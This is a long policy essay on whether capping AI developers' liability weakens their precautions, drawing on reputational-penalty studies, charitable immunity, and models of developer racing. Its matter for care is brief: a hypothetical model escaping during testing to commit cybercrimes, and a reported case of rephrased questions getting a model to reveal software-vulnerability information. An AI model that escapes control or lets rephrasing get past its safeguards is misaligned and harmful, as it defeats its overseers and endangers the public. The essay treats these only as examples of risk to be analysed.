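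Customers can also punish a company for a fault its product doesn't have. Audi's US sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although a government study later found that driver error was the cause. If a developer expects customers to react as strongly to rumors as to real faults, it has less incentive to fix the faults.

Pollution seems to cost companies much less in lost reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the market value of polluters fell significantly, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties and grew with them. According to a note of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, the study measured share prices over two days around the first press report of each of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and compared the losses with the fines documented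 for 148 of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent data. If AI accidents resembled these violations, R would be close to zero and the top row of the table would apply.

Accounting fraud is at the other extreme. According to *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, lost reputation made up about two thirds of the fall in the value of companies that had misstated their accounts, and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Companies apparently lose most when they harm the people they do business with. The companies that misstated their accounts had deceived investors, whose money they needed, whereas polluters mostly harm people who neither buy from them nor lend to them.

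Trout gives two examples of AI catastrophes that differ in this way. In one, a business uses a coding agent that introduces a bug, shutting down systems across the economy. In the other, a model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Businesses would have an immediate reason to drop the coding agent. Some might also leave the developer whose model escaped, since it might not be able to protect their data either. But if a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, an accounting firm using the same chatbot would have no new reason to doubt its accounting work.

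The pollution studies may still underestimate how much an AI catastrophe would harm a developer. Few of the 478 violations can have been disasters on that scale, and an average loss close to zero can hide a few very large ones. A developer known for safety might also have more to lose. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research by Rhee and Haunschild showing that companies with better reputations suffer larger market penalties per incident. This would matter most for Anthropic, which has made caution part of its appeal to customers.

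### Whether markets and regulators make liability unnecessary

Polinsky and Shavell argue that for many widely sold products, liability to customers adds too little safety to justify its cost. If buyers value a precaution, a company can charge for it. If they overlook a danger, a regulator may still require the precaution. Carmakers, for example, began fitting electronic stability control, which prevents skids, before any rule required it. They did so because buyers wanted it, so the threat of a lawsuit would have added nothing.

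Liability helps when markets and regulators both fail. Buyers and regulators might not see the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, but the manufacturer could still fit one to avoid being sued. Polinsky and Shavell add that a court might also miss the shield's value because it lacks the same information. They also note that for every dollar victims receive through product liability, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

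Popular chatbots are widely sold products, and journalists and regulators watch them closely, so the argument applies reasonably well to their everyday faults. Polinsky and Shavell say markets respond weakly to harms that are infrequent, hard to trace, slow to appear or concealed. Many of the worst AI risks fit that description, so the argument doesn't apply well to catastrophes.

Polinsky and Shavell also exclude harm to strangers from their argument against liability. A pizza parlor loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Their other example is Exxon, whose revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. One quarter's revenue is weak evidence because it depends heavily on the price of oil, but the pollution studies support the same conclusion. Citing Polinsky and Shavell in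 favor of capping liability for AI catastrophes would therefore apply their argument to the kind of harm for which they think the case for liability is strongest.

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) replies that the argument fails even for customers. It points out that the studies behind the argument measured what happened when courts moved from negligence to stricter rules, and that none tried to estimate how safe products would be without liability. This is a strong objection to abolishing liability but a weaker one to capping it, because a cap changes liability without removing it. Studies of smaller legal changes are therefore more relevant to a cap.

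Goldberg and Zipursky also object that customers learn about dangers slowly. Defective Firestone tires had probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. But lawsuits also come after the harm, and the prospect of either lawsuits or lost sales can deter a company. The delay still matters because a company can keep earning money in the meantime, and the managers who chose the risk may have left by the time sales fall.

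Their best point is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation depend on one another. A lawsuit can uncover a company's internal documents, and news coverage of them can drive away customers and attract regulators. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it little weight. In the example, it makes part of R depend on liability. If abolishing liability halved R from $50 billion to $25 billion because fewer people learned what the developer had done, spending on precautions would fall to $161 million rather than to $230 million. A $10 billion cap would probably preserve most of this effect, since victims would still have plenty of reason to sue, but full immunity would not.

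Finally, they argue that if liability and regulation achieve the same thing, this is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability. They cite George Eads and Peter Reuter's interviews with executives of large companies for a 1983 study, which found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did. The executives were less sure what the law required of them, because its signals often gave no clear direction. The interviews are old, and executives may misjudge their own motives, but the findings contradict the idea that companies facing pressure from customers and regulators ignore the courts.

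### When one developer's disaster hurts the others

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which damaged public confidence in the whole nuclear industry. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to do the same to confidence in AI developers.

The damage is more likely to spread to competitors if people blame the technology rather than the company. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to cheating on emissions tests, other German carmakers suffered too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites an estimate that the damage to their reputations was equivalent to losing 34.6 percent of their annual US sales, or 23.5 percent after counting the customers they gained from Volkswagen. But when a 2007 analysis linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart problems, patients switched to a rival drug of the same type. Among Medicaid patients in the Northeast, Avandia's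 share of prescriptions for that type fell from 56 to 19 percent. An AI developer might likewise gain customers from a competitor's accident, unless the accident convinced the public that all such models were dangerous.

When one developer's accident also hurts its competitors, developers take too little care because each ignores the others' losses. Suppose the accident would cost the responsible developer $50 billion in company value and its competitors another $80 billion. Under the $10 billion cap, the developer spends $236 million on precautions, but it would spend $328 million if it also counted its competitors' losses. A developer may take even less care if it thinks a careless competitor will probably ruin the industry's reputation anyway, since its own precautions then protect less.

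The same losses give developers a reason to police one another. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and presses weaker operators to improve. Trout suggests that insurers could play a similar role, as American car insurers did when they jointly funded an institute that researches safety technology and publishes crash ratings. An insurer covering several competing developers has a reason to pay for safety research that benefits them all. But Trout warns that insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

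Mutual policing is also harder when companies compete for customers. In the economic models Trout reviews, reputation becomes less effective at keeping products safe as competition increases, whether companies have separate reputations or share one. Mutual policing was easier for nuclear operators because they mostly sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector from a competitor would learn about unreleased models as well as safety.

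### Government restrictions

Governments can impose heavy losses on a company for harming strangers, even when its customers would have stayed. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of a report to regulators. Regulators stopped its cars from operating, and Cruise never recovered its market position, a loss that damages for one injured pedestrian could not have caused.

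A government can also act before anyone suffers harm. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and had told the White House.

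Unlike a plaintiff, the government did not have to show an injury or prove that Anthropic's carelessness had caused it. Restrictions of this kind can therefore address risks for which q is close to zero, such as the risk that someone uses a model to help cause a pandemic and nobody can trace it to the model.

The potential cost was also larger than many court judgments. Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion, so a 5 percent fall would have cost its owners $50 billion, five times the $10 billion cap in the example. Any such loss was temporary, since investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion five months later. But a developer could not have known in advance how long an order would stay in force. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

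Whether that fear produces useful precautions depends on what triggers an order. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said competing models could reveal the same information without special prompting. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public about how we are determining this". If developers can't tell which precautions would keep their models on the market, they may delay releases or spend more on lobbying instead of fixing the most dangerous faults.

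A government can even punish a developer for being cautious. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, the company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

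## How nonprofit and mission-driven organizations respond to lawsuits

The calculations so far have assumed that a developer cares only about money. Anthropic, however, put government business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and a company interested only in profit might have tried harder to keep that business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls it. Liability could matter less, just as much, or more to a developer with a sincere mission.

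### What a mission could change

People who run an organization to do good may take care simply because they don't want to hurt anyone, in which case the threat of damages adds little. In the running example, an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the developer has a 30 percent chance of being held liable. If its leaders count each dollar of harm to strangers as though it cost the company 50 cents, they have as much reason for care as the company in the earlier table that stood to lose $50 billion of its value. A $10 billion cap then cuts their spending on precautions by only about 15 percent. If they count each dollar as 5 cents, the cap cuts that spending by about three quarters. A cap is therefore harmless only if leaders care a great deal about strangers, not just more than other executives do.

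Such concern has one clear advantage over liability because it doesn't depend on anyone tracing the harm. In the pandemic example, where victims had only a 1 percent chance of holding the developer liable, leaders who counted half the harm as their own would still spend about $232 million.

Damages also take money from the mission. A charity that pays $1 million to an injured patient has $1 million less for treating others, so its leaders may dislike the loss as much as shareholders would. If so, liability would affect a nonprofit about as much as a business. Anthropic's founders could have a similar reason to avoid damages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At the offering price of $83, those pledges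 are together worth about $112 billion. A judgment that cut the share price by a tenth would reduce their value by about $11 billion.

But a mission can also justify taking risks, because leaders may believe that if they wait, someone less careful will get there first. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but would also give a reckless competitor a 10 percent chance of reaching the market first with a model that has a 10 percent chance of causing the same accident. Waiting would reduce the risk from the developer's own model by 0.5 percentage points but add 1 percentage point of risk from the competitor's, so leaders who cared only about preventing accidents would release the model now.

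Liability pushes these leaders toward waiting, because a court holds a developer liable for the accidents its own model causes but gives it no credit for accidents it prevents elsewhere. If the developer were certain to pay, waiting would save it $500 million in expected damages. This pressure is useful if the leaders have exaggerated the danger from competitors, as people who already want to go ahead easily might. If they have judged that danger correctly, liability makes the accident more likely.

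### When victims could not sue charities

American charities once had broad immunity from negligence suits. Fisch (1964), in *Charitable Liability for Tort*, traces the rule to an 1876 decision by a Massachusetts court that apparently did not know English judges had already overruled the case it relied on. The main justification was that damages would drain money from the mission. Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Immunity Laws* quotes a New Jersey court that later defended the rule by reasoning that donors expect their gifts to further a charity's goals rather than to "satisfy lawsuits".

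Judges gradually rejected this argument. In *President & Directors of Georgetown College v. Hughes*, an influential early opinion by Rutledge (1942) held a charity liable for an employee's negligence. New Jersey's Supreme Court called the immunity of nonprofit hospitals outdated and unjust, according to Casemine's *Rejection of Charitable Immunity in Nonprofit Hospitals*. LexPlug's *Albritton v. Neighborhood Centers Ass'n for Child Development* explains that the Ohio court compared leaving a victim uncompensated to forcing the victim to make a donation. The court also dismissed the fear that lawsuits would ruin charities, since most states had already abolished immunity without that happening.

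Some states kept part of charities' protection from liability. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Making Charities Accountable* describes a Massachusetts limit of $20,000 on what a victim could collect from a charity. Maryland still has the traditional doctrine, which the victims' advocate Marci Hamilton criticizes for shielding institutions even in cases of egregious misconduct.

Abolishing immunity greatly increased nonprofit hospitals' liability exposure, so it should be a good test of whether they respond. However, the main studies measured what hospitals charged or spent, not how many patients they injured. *The Impact of Changes in Judicial Doctrine* (1979) looked at the 32 states that had abolished immunity since the Second World War. Its year-by-year comparison of room charges across states was inconclusive. But over the two, four and six years after abolition, charges almost always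 rose more in those states than in states that hadn't changed their rule.

*Changing the Common Law* (1982) followed hospital costs in 24 states from 1951 to 1971 and found that the effect of abolishing charitable immunity varied widely. Abolition had no discernible effect on costs in states that acted after Medicare and Medicaid began paying for much medical care.

Higher charges could mean that hospitals hired more nurses, or only that they passed on the cost of liability insurance. A better test would compare injuries at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the same state, because abolishing charitable immunity changed the law only for nonprofits. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about the effect of a mission on its own, since doctors at both kinds of hospital have professional duties and usually carry insurance.

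### Volunteers who feared being sued

The most detailed study of immunity among nonprofits concerns volunteers. Between 1984 and 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia protected volunteers in general from at least some negligence suits, and Congress extended similar protection to the remaining states in 1997. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) compared volunteering under the different rules, using surveys of 19,132 people between 1988 and 2001.

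Where volunteers had immunity from liability, 57 percent of people had volunteered in the previous year, compared with 48 percent elsewhere. The gap was still 8 to 9 percentage points after Horwitz and Mead accounted for age, income, education, religion and other characteristics. If immunity caused the gap, the prospect of liability had kept many people from volunteering.

However, when Horwitz and Mead allowed for changes in volunteering from one survey year to the next, the effect fell to about zero for weaker immunity and 3 points for stronger immunity, neither statistically significant. They argue that this test can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the survey years because the two overlap too closely. But after the 1997 federal law, volunteering rose no faster in states where the law created new protection than in states that already had protection.

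The study also measures how much people volunteer, not how carefully they do it. The risk of a lawsuit was tiny. Horwitz and Mead found only seven reported decisions between 1978 and 2006 in which someone had sued an ordinary volunteer for plain negligence. If people did respond, they feared lawsuits far more than the risk justified. A developer with a legal department should judge its exposure more accurately.

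Immunity from liability made no significant difference among people who had been asked to volunteer. That fits the idea that liability has little further effect on people with a strong social or moral motive, though Horwitz and Mead suspect that recruiters simply approach people who are already willing.

Organizations also seem to have responded. Horwitz and Mead cite a 1988 Gallup survey in which 14 percent of nonprofit executives said they had eliminated programs because of liability risk. In a 1986 survey of nonprofit and business leaders, 6 percent had lost a director over liability, while a larger share had adopted new procedures, such as better internal reporting. Executives had an obvious reason to complain about liability, and campaigners for immunity used both surveys.

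Horwitz and Mead cite evidence that some other nonprofits responded by reorganizing to keep their assets separate from their risky activities, much as companies do with subsidiaries. This left victims uncompensated and gave the nonprofits less reason to manage risk. These nonprofits clearly cared about damages, but their missions did not stop them from protecting their assets at the expense of the people they injured.

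### The Boy Scouts and the Catholic Church

The Catholic Church and the Boy Scouts of America, both mission-driven organizations, faced large numbers of lawsuits over sexual abuse. Both had known about abusers in their ranks for decades, which is strong evidence that a mission does not guarantee care. Both later adopted much stricter rules. In June 2002 the US bishops committed every diocese to checking the backgrounds of people who work with children and reporting allegations to the authorities. The Boy Scouts made child-protection training compulsory for all registered volunteers in June 2010, weeks after an Oregon jury awarded $18.5 million in punitive damages to a man who, as a boy, had been abused by a scout leader.

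The timing suggests that lawsuits mattered, but the organizations faced other pressures at the same time. The bishops acted five months after the Boston Globe began publishing its investigation of the city's archdiocese, when prosecutors were also asking questions and donors were angry. Insurers also had reason to demand better rules, because they paid part of the compensation. The Boy Scouts adopted their training rule before their 2020 bankruptcy, so the about 82,000 abuse claims filed in that case cannot explain it, though earlier suits might.

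In 2003 the Boston archdiocese agreed to pay $85 million to about 550 victims, or roughly $155,000 each, almost eight times Massachusetts's $20,000 limit on charities' liability. The victims could also sue individual church officials, whom the limit did not protect in the same way, so the archdiocese had some legal reason to pay more. Still, publicity and moral pressure probably account for much of the difference.

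Lawsuits had helped create that publicity. Many of the church records that the Globe published came from civil cases, after a judge unsealed them. Goldberg and Zipursky described this process. The low cap on damages did not stop it in Boston, which supports the view that a cap can leave much of the reputational threat in place. Unlike the abuse survivors, though, victims of an AI catastrophe might not know which institution had failed them.

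### When paying replaces guilt

Liability could make a mission-driven organization less careful if its staff came to see harm as something the organization pays for rather than something wrong. The usual evidence is an experiment at ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published it in 2000, and the Fines and Fees Justice Center summarizes it in *A Fine Is A Price*.

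According to Zviran, a consultancy, each center had averaged eight late pickups a week. The centers then fined parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late pickups rose steadily until they had about doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently decided they were now paying for the extra time.

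Living Economics points out that this fine resembled an ordinary price. The centers added it to the monthly bill, charged the same amount however late the parent was, and did not tell parents which others had paid. A lawsuit, by contrast, publicly accuses the company of wrongdoing, and the damages usually rise with the harm. A review in Jotwell similarly describes tort as "a law of wrongs, not a law of permissions and fees". The laboratory experiments described earlier also suggest that liability can strengthen people's sense of obligation.

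The size of the payment matters too. Few parents would have come late for a fine of $300, whatever they felt about the teacher. A developer facing a $10 billion judgment has a strong financial reason to be careful, even if the prospect weakens its moral reason. Large companies also have finance staff who already treat many harms as costs, so liability may displace less guilt there. That displacement is more plausible among the researchers who decide whether a test result is worrying enough to report.

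If payment can displace a developer's sense of responsibility, the policy most likely to cause this is a regular fee for a government backstop, which a developer would pay without anyone accusing it of carelessness. Trout's proposed fee would at least rise with the developer's risk, unlike the daycare fine. The daycare experiment gives little support to a liability cap, though, because removing the fine didn't restore the parents' guilt, and lowering damages might not restore a developer's sense of responsibility.

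### Who could stop a risky release

Leaders' good intentions affect a release only if those leaders can prevail over people who disagree. Executives make most release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table summarizes who has the formal power to overrule them if a model looked profitable but dangerous. It is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and, for OpenAI, on Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026).

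| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Its power over the board | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Appoints every director |
| Its power over a particular release | None directly | Its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions |
| Who controls ordinary shareholder votes | The seven founders, through one share with 50.1 percent of the votes | The Foundation controls board appointments whatever other investors want |

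Both are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's legal designers, presents this requirement mainly as a freedom to pursue all three at once.

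The duty therefore protects directors who turn down a profitable release, but it hardly forces them to turn one down. Directors who weighed the risks honestly and then approved the release would have met the duty. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty. A non-shareholder whom the model might injure can't use it to stop a release and could only bring a tort claim after being harmed.

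Anthropic's trust could respond to a reckless decision by replacing directors, but this is slow when a release is days away. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October, shortly before the company went public. The trust could fill four of them, but one of the four was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

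Lichtenberg lists the trustees as the head of a global health organization, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. With these backgrounds, the trustees may be good at noticing a conflict of interest but less able to dispute an engineer's claim that a model is safe.

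The founders' control is more secure. New shares cannot dilute their 50.1 percent of the vote, which they keep until the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Anthropic's response to liability will therefore depend heavily on what the seven founders believe about the risks and whether they think a competitor would do worse.

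OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can veto a decision without replacing anyone. State attorneys general also require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, which gives them some grounds to intervene. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, says that chief executive Sam Altman selected the current board. Directors who approved a strategy for the company may be reluctant to veto its results to protect the mission.

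A nonprofit board's formal control can fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. The safety-focused directors lost their seats. Fried and Idan Reiter argue that the directors harmed investors and set back the cause they were trying to protect.

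They compare this to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode the decision a year later and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried prefers Anthropic's original arrangement, in which a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the trust, because trustees who fear removal won't push too far. That fear is also a weakness for safety, because the trustees would be most likely to give way when a release was worth the most money.

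A director who wants to delay a release has to persuade colleagues with different priorities, and liability can help by putting a dollar figure on the danger. If the model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident and the company was certain to pay, the director could point to $1 billion in expected damages. If liability were capped at $10 billion, that figure would fall to $100 million, and the director would have to rely more on the colleagues' concern for strangers.

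## Competition between developers

A director who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers and investors to competitors that release first. Trout considers this race for market share one of the main reasons developers neglect catastrophic risks. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, valuations that make sense only if they expect a few companies to dominate an enormous market. The companies' leaders also talk about advanced AI as though it will decide humanity's future. Trout points out that if they believe this, it affects their behavior whether or not it is true.

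Trout adds that a startup losing money quickly may not survive if it falls behind, because its investors will stop funding it, so its managers will worry more about a competitor's next model than about a lawsuit over an unlikely disaster. This argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus.

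### How rivalry lowers safety

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. But safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

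A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a competitor wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win by choosing a lower safety level than the leader, but this raises its risk of disaster. It prefers to do so if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore Δ/e (or 1, if that is lower). If the two are equally capable and mind losing at all, this maximum is zero.

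Safety falls as the number of teams rises because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams with e = 0.5 have a 42 percent chance of disaster on average. With five teams the chance rises to 67 percent, and if e also rises to 1, it reaches 83 percent. The paper also finds that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities.

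The model does not include liability, but it can be extended by requiring the team that causes a disaster to also pay damages L, measured as a multiple of the value of winning. With e = 1, the leader would then choose a safety level of Δ + L/(1 + L), up to 1. Two equally capable teams would choose 0.5 if damages equaled the value of winning, but only 0.09 if a cap cut damages to a tenth of that value. Liability raises safety in this model because it makes undercutting less attractive to the runner-up, which lets the leader slow down.

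### When everyone shares the disaster

It seems natural that a large enough disaster would frighten any developer into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't if the disaster would hurt everyone equally. Two players, which Tan thinks of as states, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. In the version where the winner takes everything, their payoffs are

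Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is each player's loss if there is a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying the AI. A player bears the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

In an invented example, deployment costs $100 billion, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and a disaster would cost each player $10 trillion. A player will race to deploy once the AI is worth $111 billion. If it counted its own expected losses from a disaster, it would wait until the AI was worth $1.22 trillion, or $2.33 trillion if it also counted the other player's losses. Tan calls the range between $111 billion and $1.22 trillion the "suicide region".

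Private liability breaks the symmetry because only the leader pays it. If the leader would owe $200 billion after a disaster, it waits until the AI is worth $133 billion. With a $10 billion cap, it waits only until the AI is worth $112 billion. Tan calculates that liability must reach twice D, or $20 trillion here, before the leader waits as long as would be best for both players, and no company could pay that much. In this model, liability delays deployment and a cap removes most of the delay, but the amounts a developer could pay are far below what would stop the race.

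Tan proposes making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's equations, however, the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. Forfeiting the deposit after every uncertified release would be a much stronger deterrent. If a release has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, losing $20 billion for certain deters it as much as owing $200 billion after the disaster. But a developer that obtained the certificate would keep its deposit, so the result would depend on how demanding the certifier was, much as the effect of a negligence rule depends on what courts require.

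The cancellation also depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and at the same risk. If waiting gave both players time to make the AI safer, D would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players can still decide whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can last if the loss from a disaster would exceed the gain from going first.

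Tan also estimates the dollar effect of the fear, described earlier, that a less careful competitor will finish first. If the leader thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its competitor's only 85 percent, going first seems to save it $500 billion in expected losses. Liability would have to be $5 trillion to offset that belief alone. Tan therefore also suggests sharing the winner's profits, which would weaken the reason for racing instead of penalizing its results. With these numbers, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the profits.

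### What makes developers hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each reason for racing matters. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going slowly gives safety research time to accumulate, but a catastrophe at any one developer would destroy the value of all three.

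A developer will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and for each of N competing developers it is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · w

The discount rate r reflects developers' preference for earlier profits. Each developer counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe, which multiplies r by N. The last term represents the contest for commercial leadership, where κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning and w is the prize as a share of the industry's value. In Gan's main example, the hurdle is the sum of 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.5 percent for the losses each developer ignores, and 7.5 percent for the contest. If one rule set the pace for all developers, only the 0.25 percent would remain.

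| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the industry's losses from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only its own losses | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan doesn't model liability, but the second row shows roughly what effect it could have if each developer had to compensate the others for their losses. When developers are racing, the chance of catastrophe falls by 42 percentage points. Without the race, making them count all the losses lowers it by only 6 points, from 12 to 6 percent. Holding developers responsible therefore reduces the risk more when competition is fierce, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the losses gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying.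 This is a good reason to doubt that competition makes liability irrelevant. However, if a catastrophe destroyed every developer, nobody would be left to pay compensation.

Gan's numbers are illustrative. Gan assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, then chose κ to produce that result, so the size of the contest term is not based on measurements of real companies. Gan also assumed the 75 percent risk. When it is lowered to 25 percent, the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 percent in the main example. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ fits the assumed behavior.

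Gan also finds that developers partly offset extra safety work by advancing capabilities faster. When all three must spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. A court that required more testing without addressing how fast developers should train new models could run into the same problem.

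### What racing does to the effect of a cap

In the running example, a developer with a 30 percent chance of being held liable and $50 billion of company value to lose spends $277 million on precautions without a liability cap and $236 million with a $10 billion cap. If each dollar spent on precautions also costs the developer nine dollars in lost lead over competitors, because testing takes time, spending falls to $47 million without the cap and $6 million with it.

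The nine-dollar figure is invented but plausible. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. If a $50 million testing program delayed that growth by a month, revenue would be about $650 million lower in the first month alone, or 13 times the cost of the tests. However, revenue isn't profit, and few delays would hold back a whole company's growth.

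The table shows what happens as a lead becomes more valuable. The remaining risk is in brackets.

| Lost lead per dollar of precaution | Spending without a cap | Spending with a $10 billion cap | Risk added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $277 million (0.13%) | $236 million (0.19%) | 0.06 points |
| $1 | $208 million (0.25%) | $167 million (0.38%) | 0.13 points |
| $4 | $116 million (0.63%) | $75 million (0.94%) | 0.32 points |
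| $9 | $47 million (1.25%) | $6 million (1.89%) | 0.64 points |
| $12 | $21 million (1.63%) | Nothing (2%) | 0.38 points |
| $15 or more | Nothing (2%) | Nothing (2%) | None |

In the first four rows, the cap removes the same $41 million of precautions. But a developer in a race has already given up most of its precautions and kept those that reduce risk the most, so losing $41 million of them adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk instead of 0.06. The cap has no effect only when racing drives precautions to zero even without the cap. Racing can therefore make a developer much less careful and still leave it responsive to liability.

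The $41 million is constant because the assumed curve has each $100 million remove the same fraction of the remaining risk. If instead the first $100 million halves the risk and it takes $300 million in total to cut it to a quarter, the cap removes $74 million of precautions without racing and about $24 million with it. Racing then weakens the response, but the risk added by the cap still rises, from 0.11 percentage points without racing to 0.36 with it.

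A developer may also keep or lose its lead all at once. If a competitor is days from releasing a similar model, the first week of testing loses the lead, and further testing loses little more. On the original curve, a developer in that position takes full precautions if the lead is worth less than about $1.2 billion, but the cap lowers that threshold to about $720 million. If the lead is worth an amount between those two values, the cap leads the developer to take no precautions at all. If it is worth more than about $1.2 billion, the cap changes nothing, as its supporters argue.

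### One developer or all of them

The estimate of nine dollars of lost lead is based on the assumption that competitors don't slow down. If a rule made every developer run the same tests, none would fall behind by running them, and the developer in the example would have reason to go back to spending $277 million. One company can do much less by itself. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three.

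Tort law is somewhere in between. It applies to every developer that American courts can reach, so it doesn't single out the cautious ones. But it makes developers pay for harm without setting a common pace, so each can still gain a lead by testing less than the others. A negligence standard could set a common pace if everyone complied. In the example, though, even without a cap, a developer would ignore a $300 million standard if each dollar of precaution cost it more than about 58 cents in lost lead.

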